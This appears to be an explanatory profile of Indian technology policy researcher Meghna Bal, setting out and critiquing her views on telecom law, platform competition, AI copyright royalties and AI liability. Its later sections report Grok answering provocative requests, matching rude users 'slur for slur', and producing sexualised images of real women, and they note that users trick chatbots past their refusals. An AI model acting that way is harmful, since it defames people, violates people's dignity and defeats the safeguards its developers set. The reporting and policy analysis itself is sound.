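# Meghna Bal: legal career and technology policy work at the Esya Centre

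## Who is Meghna Bal, and how did she come to lead the Esya Centre?

Meghna Bal is an Indian lawyer and technology policy researcher who directs the Esya Centre, a technology policy think tank in New Delhi. She also advises Koan Advisory Group, a technology policy consulting firm in the same city. She writes opinion columns and research papers on how India should regulate telecoms, large digital platforms and artificial intelligence. India has been rewriting its rules in these fields, with a Telecommunications Bill in December 2023 and, in early 2024, a government advisory on AI and a draft Digital Competition Bill. *Posts by Meghna Bal*, her author page at the Indian news site ThePrint, has a column on each of them. Her range of subjects and her experience working in the blockchain and entertainment industries help explain why editors and policy bodies seek her views.

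### From golf to policy research

Bal played professional golf before she turned to policy. By January 2017 she headed policy research at Hammurabi and Solomon, a New Delhi law advisory firm, according to the author's note in Bal (2017), *Securing Property Rights in India through Distributed Ledger Technology*. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a large Indian think tank, published the paper. Later biographies leave out both the golf and the firm.

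The paper deals with a weakness in Indian land law. When a buyer registers a deed, the registrar publicly records the agreement without checking whether the seller owned the land. Registration therefore creates only a presumption of ownership, which a rival claimant can contest in court. Bal cited a backlog of 30 million court cases, 70 percent of them about land or property, and an expert estimate of $700 million a year in bribes at registrars' offices. In her view, computerising the records had not solved these problems because the government's programme still relied on officials to process deeds and verify the data.

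She proposed a blockchain as the remedy. This is a ledger of transactions that many computers hold in identical copies, so that no single official can quietly alter it. She pointed to a pilot in Sweden in which the buyer, seller, estate agent, bank and land authority all used one application and could each check the purchase agreement against a code stored on the ledger. A blockchain preserves false entries as well as true ones, and Bal conceded that somebody must still store the data accurately. She suggested that "smart contracts", agreements written as code that execute themselves once their conditions are met, could limit that person's influence. She did not present the technology as ready for use in India, which would first need a national system of digital certificates, cheap smartphones with secure hardware, and a single department in charge of registration.

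New America, a think tank in Washington, gives the fullest account of what she did next. She was a junior fellow at ORF, probably after January 2017, since the note in her land records paper does not mention the post. She then set up and led the India office of Consensys, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain and which New America calls the world's largest blockchain technology company. After that, she worked on legal and policy strategy at the Walt Disney Company. New America gives no dates for these jobs. The research interests it lists for her follow her employers' business fairly closely. They include blockchain, broadcasting and copyright, as well as competition, telecommunications and AI.

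There is much less to report about her education. New America calls her a lawyer, as does *Meghna Bal*, a profile from the International Institute of Communications, a forum for regulators and the communications industry. An institute in New Delhi that lists her among its advisers describes her on its *Team* page as "a lawyer by training". None of the three names a degree, a law school or a year of qualification.

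Bal joined the Esya Centre as a fellow while also working as a technology policy consultant. She was still a fellow in the second half of 2021, when she appeared on the think tank's podcast, *Access*, to discuss state surveillance in India after the revelation that Pegasus spyware had been used against Indian politicians, journalists and judges. An undated biography at PYMNTS, a news site about payments, gives her a more senior title, "Head of Research & Fellow". ThePrint described her as the centre's director on 1 December 2025, so she was promoted to that post sometime in the intervening four years. Her biographies at New America and PYMNTS still give her older titles.

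### What the Esya Centre does

The Esya Centre was operating by March 2019, when one of its fellows, Shohini Sengupta, spoke at FICCI Frames, an Indian media industry conference. Its stated mission is to "generate empirical research and inform thought leadership" that leads to new policy. On its podcast page, the centre says it also aims to build India's own capacity to produce policy ideas. In a job advertisement carried by LawSikho, a legal education company, it sought a research fellow to write long reports, issue briefs, blogs, opinion pieces and responses to government consultations on technology, competition, digital markets and governance. Its podcast has also covered internet shutdowns, false news and the linking of voter rolls to Aadhaar, India's national identity number.

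The centre's work on crypto taxes shows how it uses data to argue. The main reports are by Vikash Gautam, an adjunct fellow, not by Bal. In 2022 India introduced a 30 percent tax on profits from crypto assets and began to collect 1 percent of the value of each transaction in advance, a levy known as tax deducted at source, or TDS. That November, Gautam (2022) studied the effect on trading at Indian exchanges. A larger study a year later, Gautam (2023), *Impact Assessment of Tax Deducted at Source*, estimated that between three and five million Indian users had moved to foreign exchanges, and that Rs 3,493 crore (about 35 billion rupees) of TDS had gone uncollected between July 2022 and early October 2023. The uncollected sum was 13.6 times what the government had taken in.

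Gautam reached the revenue figure in steps. He took the daily volume of trading by Indians on Binance, the largest foreign exchange, which was about $52 million. He scaled this up to cover all foreign exchanges, using Binance's share of Indian web traffic to them, then multiplied by 458 days and applied the 1 percent levy. To estimate the effect of the tax on users, he compared the change in activity on Indian exchanges with the change in Indians' activity on foreign ones:

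(Indian exchanges after − Indian exchanges before) − (foreign exchanges after − foreign exchanges before)

The second bracket is meant to represent what would have happened without the tax, but the tax affected it too. If a hundred people leave an Indian exchange for a foreign one, the first bracket falls by a hundred and the second rises by a hundred, so the formula gives a loss of two hundred. Trading plainly did move abroad, so the direction of the finding still holds, but the size of the effect is less certain. Gautam cautioned that the firms supplying his usage data had smoothed and projected it.

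The revenue argument has another problem. Gautam recommended cutting the levy from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, or replacing it with an annual report of transactions. The cut would not recover the missing TDS, because at 0.01 percent the foreign trades he counted would have yielded about Rs 35 crore, far less than the Rs 258 crore the government actually collected. He also made a better argument for the cut, that the authorities can see trades on Indian exchanges and so can charge capital gains tax on them.

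Taxsutra, a tax information service, gave the centre "knowledge support" for its 2022 report. For the 2023 report, the Bharat Web3 Association, an industry body for Indian crypto and blockchain businesses, helped gather answers from executives at seven leading Indian exchanges. Those executives named the 1 percent levy as the main reason for trading abroad, and a lower levy as the most important remedy. They may well be right, but one would expect that answer anyway, because their companies were losing customers to the tax. The opening pages of the 2023 report credit the association's help and name no funder. ThePrint's news story on the report, *Govt's 1% TDS on crypto transactions led to Rs 3,500 revenue loss*, calls the centre a not-for-profit.

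CoinDesk's *Indian Survey Reveals Impact of Crypto Taxes and Anti-Money Laundering Rules* (2024) noted that India had left the taxes unchanged since 2022, despite studies by the centre and others calling for a reduction. The article covered a new survey by the centre, which found that investors who knew the tax rules tended to invest more in crypto, especially through foreign platforms. This trend weakened after India blocked as many as nine foreign exchanges. In December 2024, ThePrint reported, the centre raised its estimate of the revenue lost since July 2022 to over Rs 6,000 crore and said a further Rs 17,700 crore could be lost over the next five years.

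### The connection with Koan

Bal and Vivan Sharan both link the Esya Centre to Koan Advisory Group. Bal directs the centre and advises the firm. Sharan is a partner at Koan, and his undated biography, *Vivan Sharan*, lists him as a member of the centre's board, though he may have left since. He was also a visiting fellow at the Observer Research Foundation, where he ran a programme on global governance, according to the foundation's *Vivan Sharan*.

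Contact between the two organisations goes back at least to 2019. Koan's blog for that March lists the line-up of a conference panel that Sharan moderated and where Sengupta spoke for the Esya Centre. The listing follows a column on Pakistan policy by a Koan associate, Mishra (2019), *Why armed escalation is not of interest*.

Koan sells advice to organisations with an interest in how India regulates technology. Sharan's clients include Fortune 500 companies, international organisations and governments, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Vivan Sharan*, which does not name them. Koan's blog does name one body the firm has worked for, the "Motion Pictures Association", evidently the trade body of the big American film studios. Koan's staff wrote up sessions of the 2019 conference for the association. The firm's staff also take public positions on regulation. In a February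 2019 column for the newspaper Mint, Sharan and his colleague Trishi Jindal wrote that prescriptive government regulation "almost always leads to excessive censorship", and praised a voluntary code that nine online video companies had adopted.

When Bal writes about a telecoms or competition bill, she is also an adviser to a firm whose clients may gain or lose money from it. Readers therefore have reason to ask who would benefit from a proposal and whether the evidence for it is independent of the affected companies. Her advisory role is not evidence that a client commissioned a column or shaped its conclusions. People who know an industry well enough to write usefully about its regulation have often worked for it or advised it, and readers can check Bal's arguments against the text of the bills.

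Readers of Bal's columns in ThePrint can find both of her roles on her author page. Her short biography at Basis Point Insight, an Indian commentary site, mentions her time at Disney but not the Esya Centre or Koan.

### Where she publishes

Bal writes mainly for ThePrint, which had published fifteen of her pieces by December 2025. Of the ten most recent, published between July 2022 and April 2025, five are on AI (including deepfakes and access to supercomputers), three on competition in digital markets and two on telecoms law. ThePrint also runs a series with Koan on subjects from data protection to television ratings. The headlines on the series page have no bylines, and nothing there connects Bal's columns with the series.

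She has published less elsewhere. In April 2025, she wrote about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for Basis Point Insight (Bal, 2025), a day before ThePrint ran her column on the same system. PYMNTS has an author page for her, and the 2017 land records paper is still available from ORF.

Bal writes about platforms and AI for readers who know some Indian internet law. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) makes most of India's rules for the internet and AI. An intermediary is an online service that carries or hosts what its users post, such as a social media platform. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000 gives intermediaries a safe harbour, meaning that they are not liable for their users' content as long as they meet certain conditions. Many of those conditions are in the IT Rules, which the government issued in 2021 and has since amended.

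## What has Bal argued about telecoms, competition and copyright?

### Messaging apps and the telecom bills

WhatsApp, Signal and similar messaging services are intermediaries, and in 2022 the Indian government proposed to regulate them as telecom services too. Its draft bill would have required licences for "over-the-top" (OTT) services, which run over another company's internet connection. The draft also let the central government intercept, monitor or block messages in a public emergency or when public safety was at risk, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Draft Indian Telecommunication Bill, 2022*. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge, presented the bill as a first step against online fraud. He told reporters that it would not force messaging apps to decrypt messages, according to Inc42's *New Telecom Bill To Have Provisions For Internet Calling, Messaging Apps*. On 13 October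 2022, a week before the consultation closed, ThePrint ran Bal's column *Signal to Telegram, India wants to monitor communication apps*. The rest of the headline rejected the telecom bill as the solution.

The government then rewrote the bill. The Telecommunications Bill 2023, which Vaishnaw introduced on 18 December, no longer mentioned OTT services. It still required companies to get government authorisation to run a network or provide telecom services, and it kept a power to intercept communications, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Telecommunications Bill, 2023*. Both houses had passed it by 21 December, and Bal welcomed it in ThePrint the next day.

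In her column, Bal argued that the government had clearly decided to leave messaging apps outside telecom law, even though the new bill defined a "message" to include videos and data streams, which covers much of what people send on WhatsApp. She wrote that the Telegraph Act of 1885 had been just as broad, so the government could have used it against the apps without a new law. Instead, it named them in the 2022 draft, received a record 900 responses and removed the reference. Bal presumed that most of the responses opposed including the apps, but the government had not published them.

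This history is decent evidence of the government's intent, but weaker evidence of what the law allows. If the 1885 Act could cover messaging apps without naming them, a 2023 law with equally broad definitions can too. The telecom operator Bharti Airtel later argued similarly that the new Act's definition left ample room to regulate the apps, according to Rediff's *Telecom Operators Want to Regulate WhatsApp, Signal, Telegram*. Airtel competes with the apps for calls and messages, so it had a commercial reason to read the Act that way.

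Bal also objected in principle to treating the two kinds of business alike. She argued that apps can never substitute for telecom services, because a messaging app needs an internet connection while a telecom company can deliver a text message without any app. Apps cannot replace the connection itself, but for a customer who already pays for mobile data, a WhatsApp call does replace an ordinary phone call. Reliance Jio, another operator, asked for "the same rules for the same or similar services" on that ground.

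She praised the bill as an example of lawmaking that responds to the public, citing the 2022 consultation. Parliament had little part in this. The lower house debated the bill for 63 minutes, while 144 opposition members of the two houses were suspended, according to The Quint's *Telecom Bill Passed in Lok Sabha With Minimum Debate*. Her column did not discuss the interception power. If Airtel has read the Act correctly, that power could extend to the messaging apps she believed the Act did not cover.

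### Rules for large digital platforms

India's competition law works *ex post*, or after the event. Under the Competition Act 2002, the Competition Commission of India (CCI) investigates a particular company and must show that it dominates a market and has abused its position. *Ex ante* rules apply before any harm occurs. Legislators restrict specific practices for every company above a given size, so the regulator doesn't have to prove harm in each case.

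In ThePrint's *Big isn't always bad*, published on 26 July 2022, Bal argued that India should not copy the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which had received final approval on 18 July. The DMA sets ex ante rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the EU identifies partly by turnover and number of users. Gatekeepers may not favour their own products over rivals' products or reuse data from one service to benefit another.

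Her main reason was that competition in India takes several forms. Foreign technology companies compete with Indian ones, hotels with Airbnb and the Indian company OYO, neighbourhood grocers with delivery apps, and small brands with conglomerates such as Tata and Reliance. Restaurants depend on food delivery apps but also have disputes with them. She wrote that a law designed to restrain large digital companies would not resolve these conflicts and might handle some of them badly.

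She also thought India was acting in the wrong order. The EU was restricting large platforms while making it easier for start-ups to list on stock exchanges and for crypto businesses to operate across borders. India, in her account, had mostly offered restrictions and taxes, including the 30 percent tax on crypto profits that the Esya Centre later studied. Her argument is more about timing than the DMA itself, and a government could accept it by restricting large platforms and easing rules for start-ups and crypto businesses at the same time.

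Her last objection was that such a law punishes companies for growing. She argued that India would one day have large digital companies of its own, and that other countries might retaliate if it singled out foreign ones. Retaliation is a serious concern for a country whose start-ups want to sell abroad. The claim about punishment is less convincing, because the law bars gatekeepers from using certain tactics without limiting their size. How much this harms a gatekeeper depends on how far its growth relied on those tactics.

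India's Ministry of Corporate Affairs released its own version anyway on 12 March 2024, a draft Digital Competition Bill for "systemically significant digital enterprises". These are platforms with at least 10 million customers or 10,000 business users that also meet certain financial tests. The bill covers services including search, social media, cloud computing, web browsers and online marketplaces.

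Bal replied six days later in a column for ThePrint, *The Draft Digital Competition Bill 2024 wields a sledgehammer where a scalpel is required*. ThePrint ran this column and the one on the DMA in its series with Koan, for which she was then a consultant.

Her best example concerned food delivery. The draft would require large platforms to let businesses that use them steer customers to their own sites. A restaurant could find a customer through a delivery app, complete the sale on its own website and avoid the app's fee. Bal thought this was unfair and would put the platforms out of business. The draft allowed a platform to restrict steering if the restriction was "integral" to its service, but it left the CCI to decide what counted as integral, so a company could not know in advance whether its business model was legal. A platform might survive by charging restaurants for a listing instead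 of for each sale, but the uncertainty she described would still burden Indian companies as well as American ones.

She had other objections:

- Limits on bundling might oblige people to download basic phone apps one by one, which would be hardest on inexperienced users.
- Platforms would need users' consent for some uses of data, which would make targeted advertising less effective for small businesses. She cited a study from the University of California, Berkeley, in which each dollar spent on online advertising brought in $3.31 of revenue.
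- Fraudsters could lure customers away from a platform with false discounts, and the platform would "presumably" be unable to intervene.

The Berkeley figure shows that online advertising pays, but not how much of the return would be lost under a consent rule. That depends on how many people refuse and how well advertisements work without their data. The fraud argument has less support. Bal predicted a surge in cyber fraud that would turn India's 800 million internet users into "800 million individual vulnerabilities", but she gave no evidence that steering rules had increased fraud anywhere. Platforms could still warn customers and remove scammers if restaurants had a right to link to their own websites.

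The main argument for the bill is that existing enforcement is too slow. Bal mentioned this complaint, calling enforcement "supposedly" sluggish, but did not answer it. The CCI took over six years to rule on a complaint against Google by the matchmaking company Matrimony.com and impose a fine, according to the Indian news outlet DNA. A fine that late does little for a competitor that has already lost its customers. The CCI had also heard complaints about exclusive contracts and unfair terms on platforms, but could only recommend that the companies regulate themselves, ProMarket (2024) recounted. Some of the complaints came from Indian start-ups. The draft bill therefore divides large Indian platforms from many of the smaller Indian firms that depend on them, much as Bal's own 2022 column would suggest.

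An earlier committee, however, had found the Competition Act flexible enough for digital markets, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The disagreement is over which mistake is worse, banning a harmless practice or stopping a harmful one years too late. Bal gives examples only of the first mistake. Her case would be stronger if she had also explained how the CCI could work faster under existing law. An opinion piece in The Week (2026) still discussed the bill as a draft in September 2026.

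### Winzo's complaint against Google

By December 2024 Bal was arguing that the CCI sometimes went too far even under the existing law. Winzo, an Indian gaming company, had complained about a pilot programme, begun in 2022, in which Google allowed rummy and daily fantasy sports into its Play Store but no other real-money games. In November 2024 the CCI ordered an investigation, finding that Google dominated the Indian market for Android app stores, among others, and that Google's choice of games could create a "two-tier market".

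In ThePrint's *Winzo-Google dispute shows India's digital policy gaps. It's beyond CCI's jurisdiction*, Bal blamed the dispute on gaps in gambling law. An 1867 Act bans gambling but exempts games of skill, and courts decide game by game which ones qualify. They had accepted rummy and fantasy sports as games of skill, which she thought was probably why Google admitted those two. In 2023 the government amended the IT Rules so that industry bodies could certify games, but never put the system into operation. Bal argued that the CCI would have had no reason to step in if the government had done so.

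She saw the same problem in the CCI's case against WhatsApp, which had told users to accept data sharing with other Meta companies or leave. The CCI's order barred the sharing even if users agreed to it, she wrote, while India's 2023 data protection law permits sharing with consent. She wanted the CCI to keep to questions of competition, because two regulators applying different laws can give a company contradictory instructions. Her objection to the Digital Competition Bill did not extend to all rules made in advance, since she also urged the government to legislate faster on new technology.

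The WhatsApp example supports her argument better than the Winzo one. Legal uncertainty may well explain Google's choice of games, but a dominant app store that admits some games and excludes others can still harm the excluded developers. Google can offer that explanation as a defence, but the CCI still has jurisdiction to investigate. Tech Policy Press treated the case as a sign that competition regulators were watching digital gatekeepers more closely.

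In response to the competition case, which Bal considered unfounded, Google offered to open its store and advertising service to all legally permitted games of skill, subject to certification. This was close to the remedy Bal had wanted from the IT Rules. But in 2025 Parliament passed a law banning all online money games, whether of skill or chance, and it took effect on 1 May 2026. Winzo asked to withdraw in August 2026, and the CCI closed the case without deciding whether Google had done anything wrong, according to Bar and Bench's *CCI closes WinZO antitrust case against Google after online gaming ban*. Bal was right that legislation would end the dispute, though she had expected it to give games of skill a route to recognition.

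### Paying for the material that trains AI

Developers train AI models on large amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. In April 2025 India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) formed a committee to examine the legal problems this raises. The committee published the first part of its working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), that December.

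Under its scheme, a developer with lawful access to a work could use it for training without asking the owner. This mandatory blanket licence would cover every such work, and no owner could opt out. The developer would file a form describing its training data. After commercialising a model, it would pay a fixed percentage of its global gross revenue, as the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2025) explained. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, which a court could review.

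A single non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect the money and pass it on to member organisations, one for each class of work, such as music or literature. Those organisations would pay individual creators who had registered their works, including non-members.

Neither industry had asked for this. Most technology companies wanted a copyright exception that would let them train on protected works for free, while content industry representatives unanimously preferred voluntary licences. The committee thought that a free exception would leave creators with no way to seek payment. It also rejected an exception with an opt-out, because small creators might not know about the right or be able to tell whether a developer had respected it. It thought voluntary licences would involve long negotiations that would burden start-ups. Nasscom, the Indian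 technology industry's trade body, had members on the committee and dissented in favour of a machine-readable opt-out.

Bal criticised the scheme in *India is trying to fix the copyright issue*, published in the Indian Express on 16 December 2025. Bal pointed to the poor record of India's welfare boards, which collect money and fail to pay it out, and to Rs 5,200 crore (52 billion rupees) in a labour welfare fund. The policy institute Takshashila (2026) drew on the article in its submission to the government, to support the warning that royalties might never reach creators.

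Under the scheme, collecting from a few AI companies is fairly easy, but paying millions of creators is hard because it means finding them, checking what they own and deciding how much each work was worth. The law firm BananaIP writes in *Gen AI, Copyrights, and Hybrid Licensing in India* that creators in a field with no working collection society might receive nothing. Takshashila also cited the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan, who expects established artists to take most of the money paid out.

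Still, the Rs 5,200 crore total does not show how badly the fund performed without the amount collected and the period involved. A labour welfare fund also differs from a music society that already has a list of members and pays them royalties. Bal's example is a good reason to demand payment deadlines and published accounts. It is weaker support for the opt-out that Takshashila and Nasscom prefer, because a creator who never hears of the right to opt out gets no payment at all. Takshashila answers that creators could form cooperatives to manage opt-outs and negotiate licences together, but this would require some of the same work of finding and organising them.

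Defenders of the scheme see it as a reasonable exchange because developers get certain and immediate access to data and creators get a legal right to a share of the proceeds. MeitY supported it and suggested that companies pay nothing until a product reaches a minimum revenue, according to Convergence Now's *Is India About to Make AI Pay for Copyrighted Content?*. This would partly address Takshashila's concern that a charge on global revenue would drive Indian start-ups abroad. Rai (2026), in *Haunsla, Eendhan, Badla*, called the plan courageous and warned that delay would weaken creators and deprive India of its leverage.

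The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026, on who owns AI output and who is liable when it infringes copyright. In October 2026 the paper had yet to appear and the committee had gone quiet, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The committee had argued against waiting for the courts to settle the law on AI training. But by August the Delhi High Court had ruled in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI, the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright (Srinivas and Vinu, *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, 2026).

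## Who does Bal think should answer for what an AI system produces?

Bal wants users, developers and platforms to share responsibility for what an AI system produces, and she would often let courts decide after the event who was at fault. She has not said how to divide that responsibility. She sets out this view mainly in two articles about Grok, a chatbot that people can question directly on the social media platform X. In March 2025, Grok's answers about Indian political leaders caused an uproar in India, and MeitY began talks with X about how the chatbot generated replies and what data lay behind them. Bal's *Grok* (2025) appeared in Basis Point Insight on 7 April, and ThePrint published her *AI regulation gets trickier with Grok. India needs adaptive, not reactionary policies* the next day.

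### Between publisher and intermediary

Bal wrote that there were two kinds of online content business before generative AI. Publishers create their own content and are liable for it. Intermediaries get safe harbour largely because they have almost no part in creating what they carry.

A chatbot does not fit the description of a publisher or an intermediary, because it composes its own text in response to a user's request. Bal therefore compared how much control each business has over what appears. A publisher controls its output almost completely, while an intermediary can do little in advance about what users post. The maker of a generative AI system has "moderate" control, because it can build in refusals but users can often trick the system into answering anyway. Grok seemed to her less restricted than its competitors. It answered requests they refused and matched rude users "slur for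 slur".

She saw some value in this looseness, and even in AI's tendency to make things up. Her example of the latter was AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The comparison is poor because scientists can test a predicted shape in a laboratory, while most readers of a false claim about a politician have no way to check it.

Tying liability to control is sensible because a company then answers only for what it could have prevented. But a company partly chooses how much control it has. If courts looked only at the control companies actually exercised, they would reward the one that installed the fewest safeguards. Courts would have to consider how much control a company could reasonably have had.

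### The four considerations

In ThePrint, Bal began with the constitutional limits on the Indian government's power to restrict speech. Article 19(2) allows restrictions on eight grounds, including defamation, morality and public order. She cited a March 2025 Supreme Court ruling that the government need not restrict speech merely because it might offend the majority. She wrote that a competent court must decide whether particular speech falls under one of the eight grounds.

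The government often acts before any court does. Akshaya Suresh, a partner at the law firm JSA, said in JSA's *Grok misuse shows weak AI guardrails; experts call for tougher penalties* that the government usually orders a platform to take down unlawful content, and that a platform that ignores the order loses its safe harbour. Most platforms will presumably comply before they contest an order, if they contest it at all.

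Bal's second consideration was context and intent. A historian who uses a chatbot to collect examples of hate speech for a book does nothing unlawful, but someone who uses one to produce and spread speech that incites violence may well be breaking the law. She concluded that a single set of rules might not suit every use of generative AI.

She then turned to Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules, which requires an intermediary to make reasonable efforts to stop users sharing prohibited content. Bal asked whether Grok is part of X's intermediary service and must therefore refuse requests that conflict with those restrictions. She also asked whether the answer would differ for Perplexity, another company's AI service that was available on X. She left both questions open.

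Rajkotwala and Ghopesh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, suggest a way to answer the first question. They read the statutory definition of an intermediary as covering particular activities performed on existing electronic records. X fits that definition when it carries a user's post. When Grok writes a reply, it has no earlier record to carry, so it is hard to call Grok an intermediary for that reply.

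Perplexity's case may well be different. An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq distinguishes "facilitative" from "integrative" uses of AI on a platform, which roughly means giving users access to an outside tool versus building in the platform's own. X could argue that it merely carries Perplexity's answers, as it carries users' posts, and that Perplexity should be responsible for them. X could hardly argue this about Grok, which comes from its own parent company.

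Finally, Bal considered the user's part in the result. Many developers build in safeguards (her example was ChatGPT refusing to recreate images of celebrities), but skilled users can get round them in ways a developer cannot easily predict. In such a case, she wrote, the company may deserve "regulatory concession and provision of safe harbour".

Existing law makes this difficult because only intermediaries get safe harbour. If Grok is not an intermediary, the duties in Rule 3(1)(b) do not apply to it, but neither does the protection. Bar and Bench's *When AI gets it wrong, who pays?* adds that Section 79 protects a platform only if it does not initiate or select the content, as the Supreme Court recognised in Shreya Singhal v. Union of India in 2015, and that a chatbot that composes an answer arguably does both. India's AI governance guidelines also recognise that safe harbour may not clearly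 apply to such systems. Parliament would probably have to create the protection Bal has in mind.

An invented case can show how the four considerations work together. Two people send Grok the same request for slogans that past agitators used against a religious minority. One is a historian who will quote them in a book. The other posts them on X the night before a march and urges readers to act on them.

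The historian's use is lawful, but a court could find that the agitator's post threatened public order. Grok's output is identical in both cases, so they differ only in context and intent. If Grok is part of X's service, X must make reasonable efforts to keep the agitator's post off the site, but it has no such duty over the historian's manuscript. Whether the company should also answer for the agitator's list depends on how he got it. Bal would lean towards protecting the company if Grok refused and he then posed as a historian, but her reason for protecting it no longer applies if Grok simply complied.

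The example supports her case against a blanket ban, which would also stop the historian. But the company cannot know what either person intends, so it has to choose one policy for both in advance. A court that later judges the company will be judging that policy. Bal does not say how good the safeguards must be before a company gets protection.

### Judging harm after the event

Bal prefers to judge AI outputs after the fact because whether they are acceptable depends on context. A screenplay may need a hateful speech that nobody should make in a public forum, and it is hard to write a rule in advance that separates the two. She argued that evaluation afterwards, often by courts, "might be a more suitable approach in many situations". She also warned against "nuisance laws" that would hold companies liable even when users deliberately sought harmful answers.

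Bal gave the example of a judgment against Air Canada, which had to pay a customer who suffered a loss after its chatbot gave them wrong information. She took this to mean that platforms hosting AI tools might be liable for what the tools tell people, whether a human or a machine wrote it. The case shows that a victim can get redress without a permit system for chatbots.

It is a less useful guide to Grok. An airline uses its chatbot to tell its own customers about its own services, and the customer has no reason to trick the chatbot. A person whom Grok defames may never have used X, and a stranger may have prompted the remark. Bal acknowledged that the position in India was still a "gray area" because both the user and the system shape the content.

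She was also concerned that start-ups may lack the resources to comply with complex rules, and wrote that policymakers tend to think of a few famous companies instead. She supported this by citing 200 applications that the government had received from AI start-ups. That figure is evidence that India has many small AI firms, but it doesn't measure what any particular rule would cost them.

Case-by-case judgment has drawbacks for small firms too. A start-up can follow a clear rule, but under Bal's approach it may learn what the law required only after someone has sued. She had made a similar complaint about the draft Digital Competition Bill. Indian courts are also slow, and Bal cited their backlog in her land records paper. A large company can wait years for a ruling more easily than a start-up or a victim can.

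### The permission rule of March 2024

Bal objects most clearly to requiring companies to get the government's permission before they release a model. On 1 March 2024, MeitY issued an advisory, effective immediately, that imposed this requirement for AI systems it considered under-tested or unreliable. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that the advisory "jolted the industry". Less than a year earlier, the government had told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI.

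The advisory did not define its main terms, including "untested" and "Indian Internet", according to IAPP's *India’s foray into regulating AI*. A minister then wrote on his personal X account that it applied to large platforms and not to start-ups, which left companies unsure whether to follow the post or the official text. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement. The ministry instead relied on companies to regulate themselves but asked them to guard against deepfakes, according to ISAS's *India’s Nimble AI Approach*.

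Bal's article in ThePrint wrongly dates the permission rule to 2023. Her Basis Point Insight article, published a day earlier, correctly dates it to 2024. She may have confused the rule with a December 2023 advisory that reminded social media companies to watch for misinformation. She had also written a column about the rule in ThePrint on 6 March 2024, while it was still in force.

In 2025 she argued that the rule would have covered harmless systems, such as the customer service bots on food delivery apps. She also argued that it was impractical, because the output of generative AI is unpredictable and so every such model is in some sense "unreliable". The second point is strong. If the word applies to every model, officials cannot use it to choose which ones to examine, and companies cannot use it to tell when they are safe to launch. But this is an objection only to that wording, and would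 not rule out a narrower requirement to test systems for specified dangers.

### Deepfakes and supercomputers

In January 2024 Bal predicted that deepfakes would be "everywhere" that year, driven by elections in India and the United States. Her column for ThePrint, *2024 will be the year of AI. Here’s what to expect*, described an undercover India Today report on a Delhi marketing agency. The agency's "political manager" told reporters that the main trend was altering the words in politicians' speeches. Bal concluded that much of the problem was offline, in the businesses willing to make such videos. She wrote that no regulation or advisory would curb the videos' spread across platforms and encrypted chat apps until the authorities had found and closed all of these businesses.

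Bal was right that a duty on platforms does not apply to the people who make the videos, and that encrypted apps are hard to police. But she expected too much of such a duty, because a rule that gets some deepfakes removed quickly can be worth having even if the suppliers stay in business.

Her September 2023 column on deepfakes for ThePrint probably proposed a different remedy. A day after it was published, the exam-coaching site IAS Score posted notes under the first part of the column's headline, *Deepfakes can cause geopolitical rifts* (2023). The notes do not name Bal but appear to summarise her column. They describe bans as ineffective because deepfakes cross borders, and suggest that G20 countries consider funding detection the way they fund energy transitions. They also say that compressing or distorting a video can defeat detection tools.

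Bal also discussed public spending in her earliest AI column, *India’s place in AI race is tied to supercomputers*, published by ThePrint in February 2023. She argued that Indian policy had concentrated on data when the country was short of computing power. She wrote that training data was plentiful, citing free collections such as the Pile, which included 196,640 books. India had installed fifteen supercomputers under a programme launched in 2015, but it had none in the world's top 100 and only two in the top 500. Research institutions drove supercomputer use in India, while industry drove it elsewhere, and she suggested incentives for private companies to take part.

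The rankings support her point about computing. Her evidence on data is weaker, because a large general collection may not include enough good text in India's many languages. Whether developers can use free books also depends on copyright law, the issue behind the later royalty plan.

### The sexualised images made with Grok

At the start of 2026, Grok caused a different kind of scandal in India by producing sexualised images of women. MeitY gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about them and told the company it could not escape responsibility by pleading safe harbour. X's reply did not satisfy the ministry. According to the Supreme Court Observer, officials asked for details of the safeguards in Grok's design, data and filters, as well as how X dealt with images once Grok had produced them.

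The Quint published an argument that X was enabling publication through its own AI service, which made Grok and the company behind it potentially liable. *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India's Response to the Grok Debacle*, in Tech Policy Press, objected that MeitY had relied almost entirely on the rules for intermediaries and had not opened an investigation of Grok as an AI system. Suresh wanted checks to block unlawful prompts and safeguards to stop illegal output when a prompt gets through.

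Sexualised images of real women who never agreed to them are a harder test for Bal's approach than insults to politicians. Context can excuse a historian's list of slurs, but it does little to excuse these images. A fixed rule against making them would block few legitimate uses. Judging an image after the event also comes too late to stop it from spreading.

Her approach does not excuse X, though. She suggested safe harbour for companies whose safeguards users had deliberately evaded, which would not protect a company whose system carries out a straightforward request. The existing rules also let MeitY act within days, partly because Grok is part of a social media platform. If a separate app had produced the same images, the ministry would first have had to show that the app was an intermediary.

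Neither article explains who pays the victim when a company receives safe harbour. The victim could sue the user who evaded the safeguards, but that person may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Bal does not say whether the victim should then bear the loss or the company should contribute even though it took reasonable care.

Others who favour shared liability also struggle with the details. In Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it*, an expert named Mohta says that liability should be "proportionate and shared among all involved parties", but someone would still have to set the proportions. According to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' report *Reforming India’s AI Liability Regime* (2026), existing law gives too little recognition to the different companies that make and supply an AI system, is unclear about what counts as a "product" or a "defect",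 and makes causation hard to establish. A victim who relies on the courts, as Bal prefers, would face all three problems.

### New rules and a planned law

India amended the IT Rules in February 2026, ten months after Bal's Grok articles. Platforms must now label content that AI has generated or altered, and take down unlawful content within three hours of an official order.

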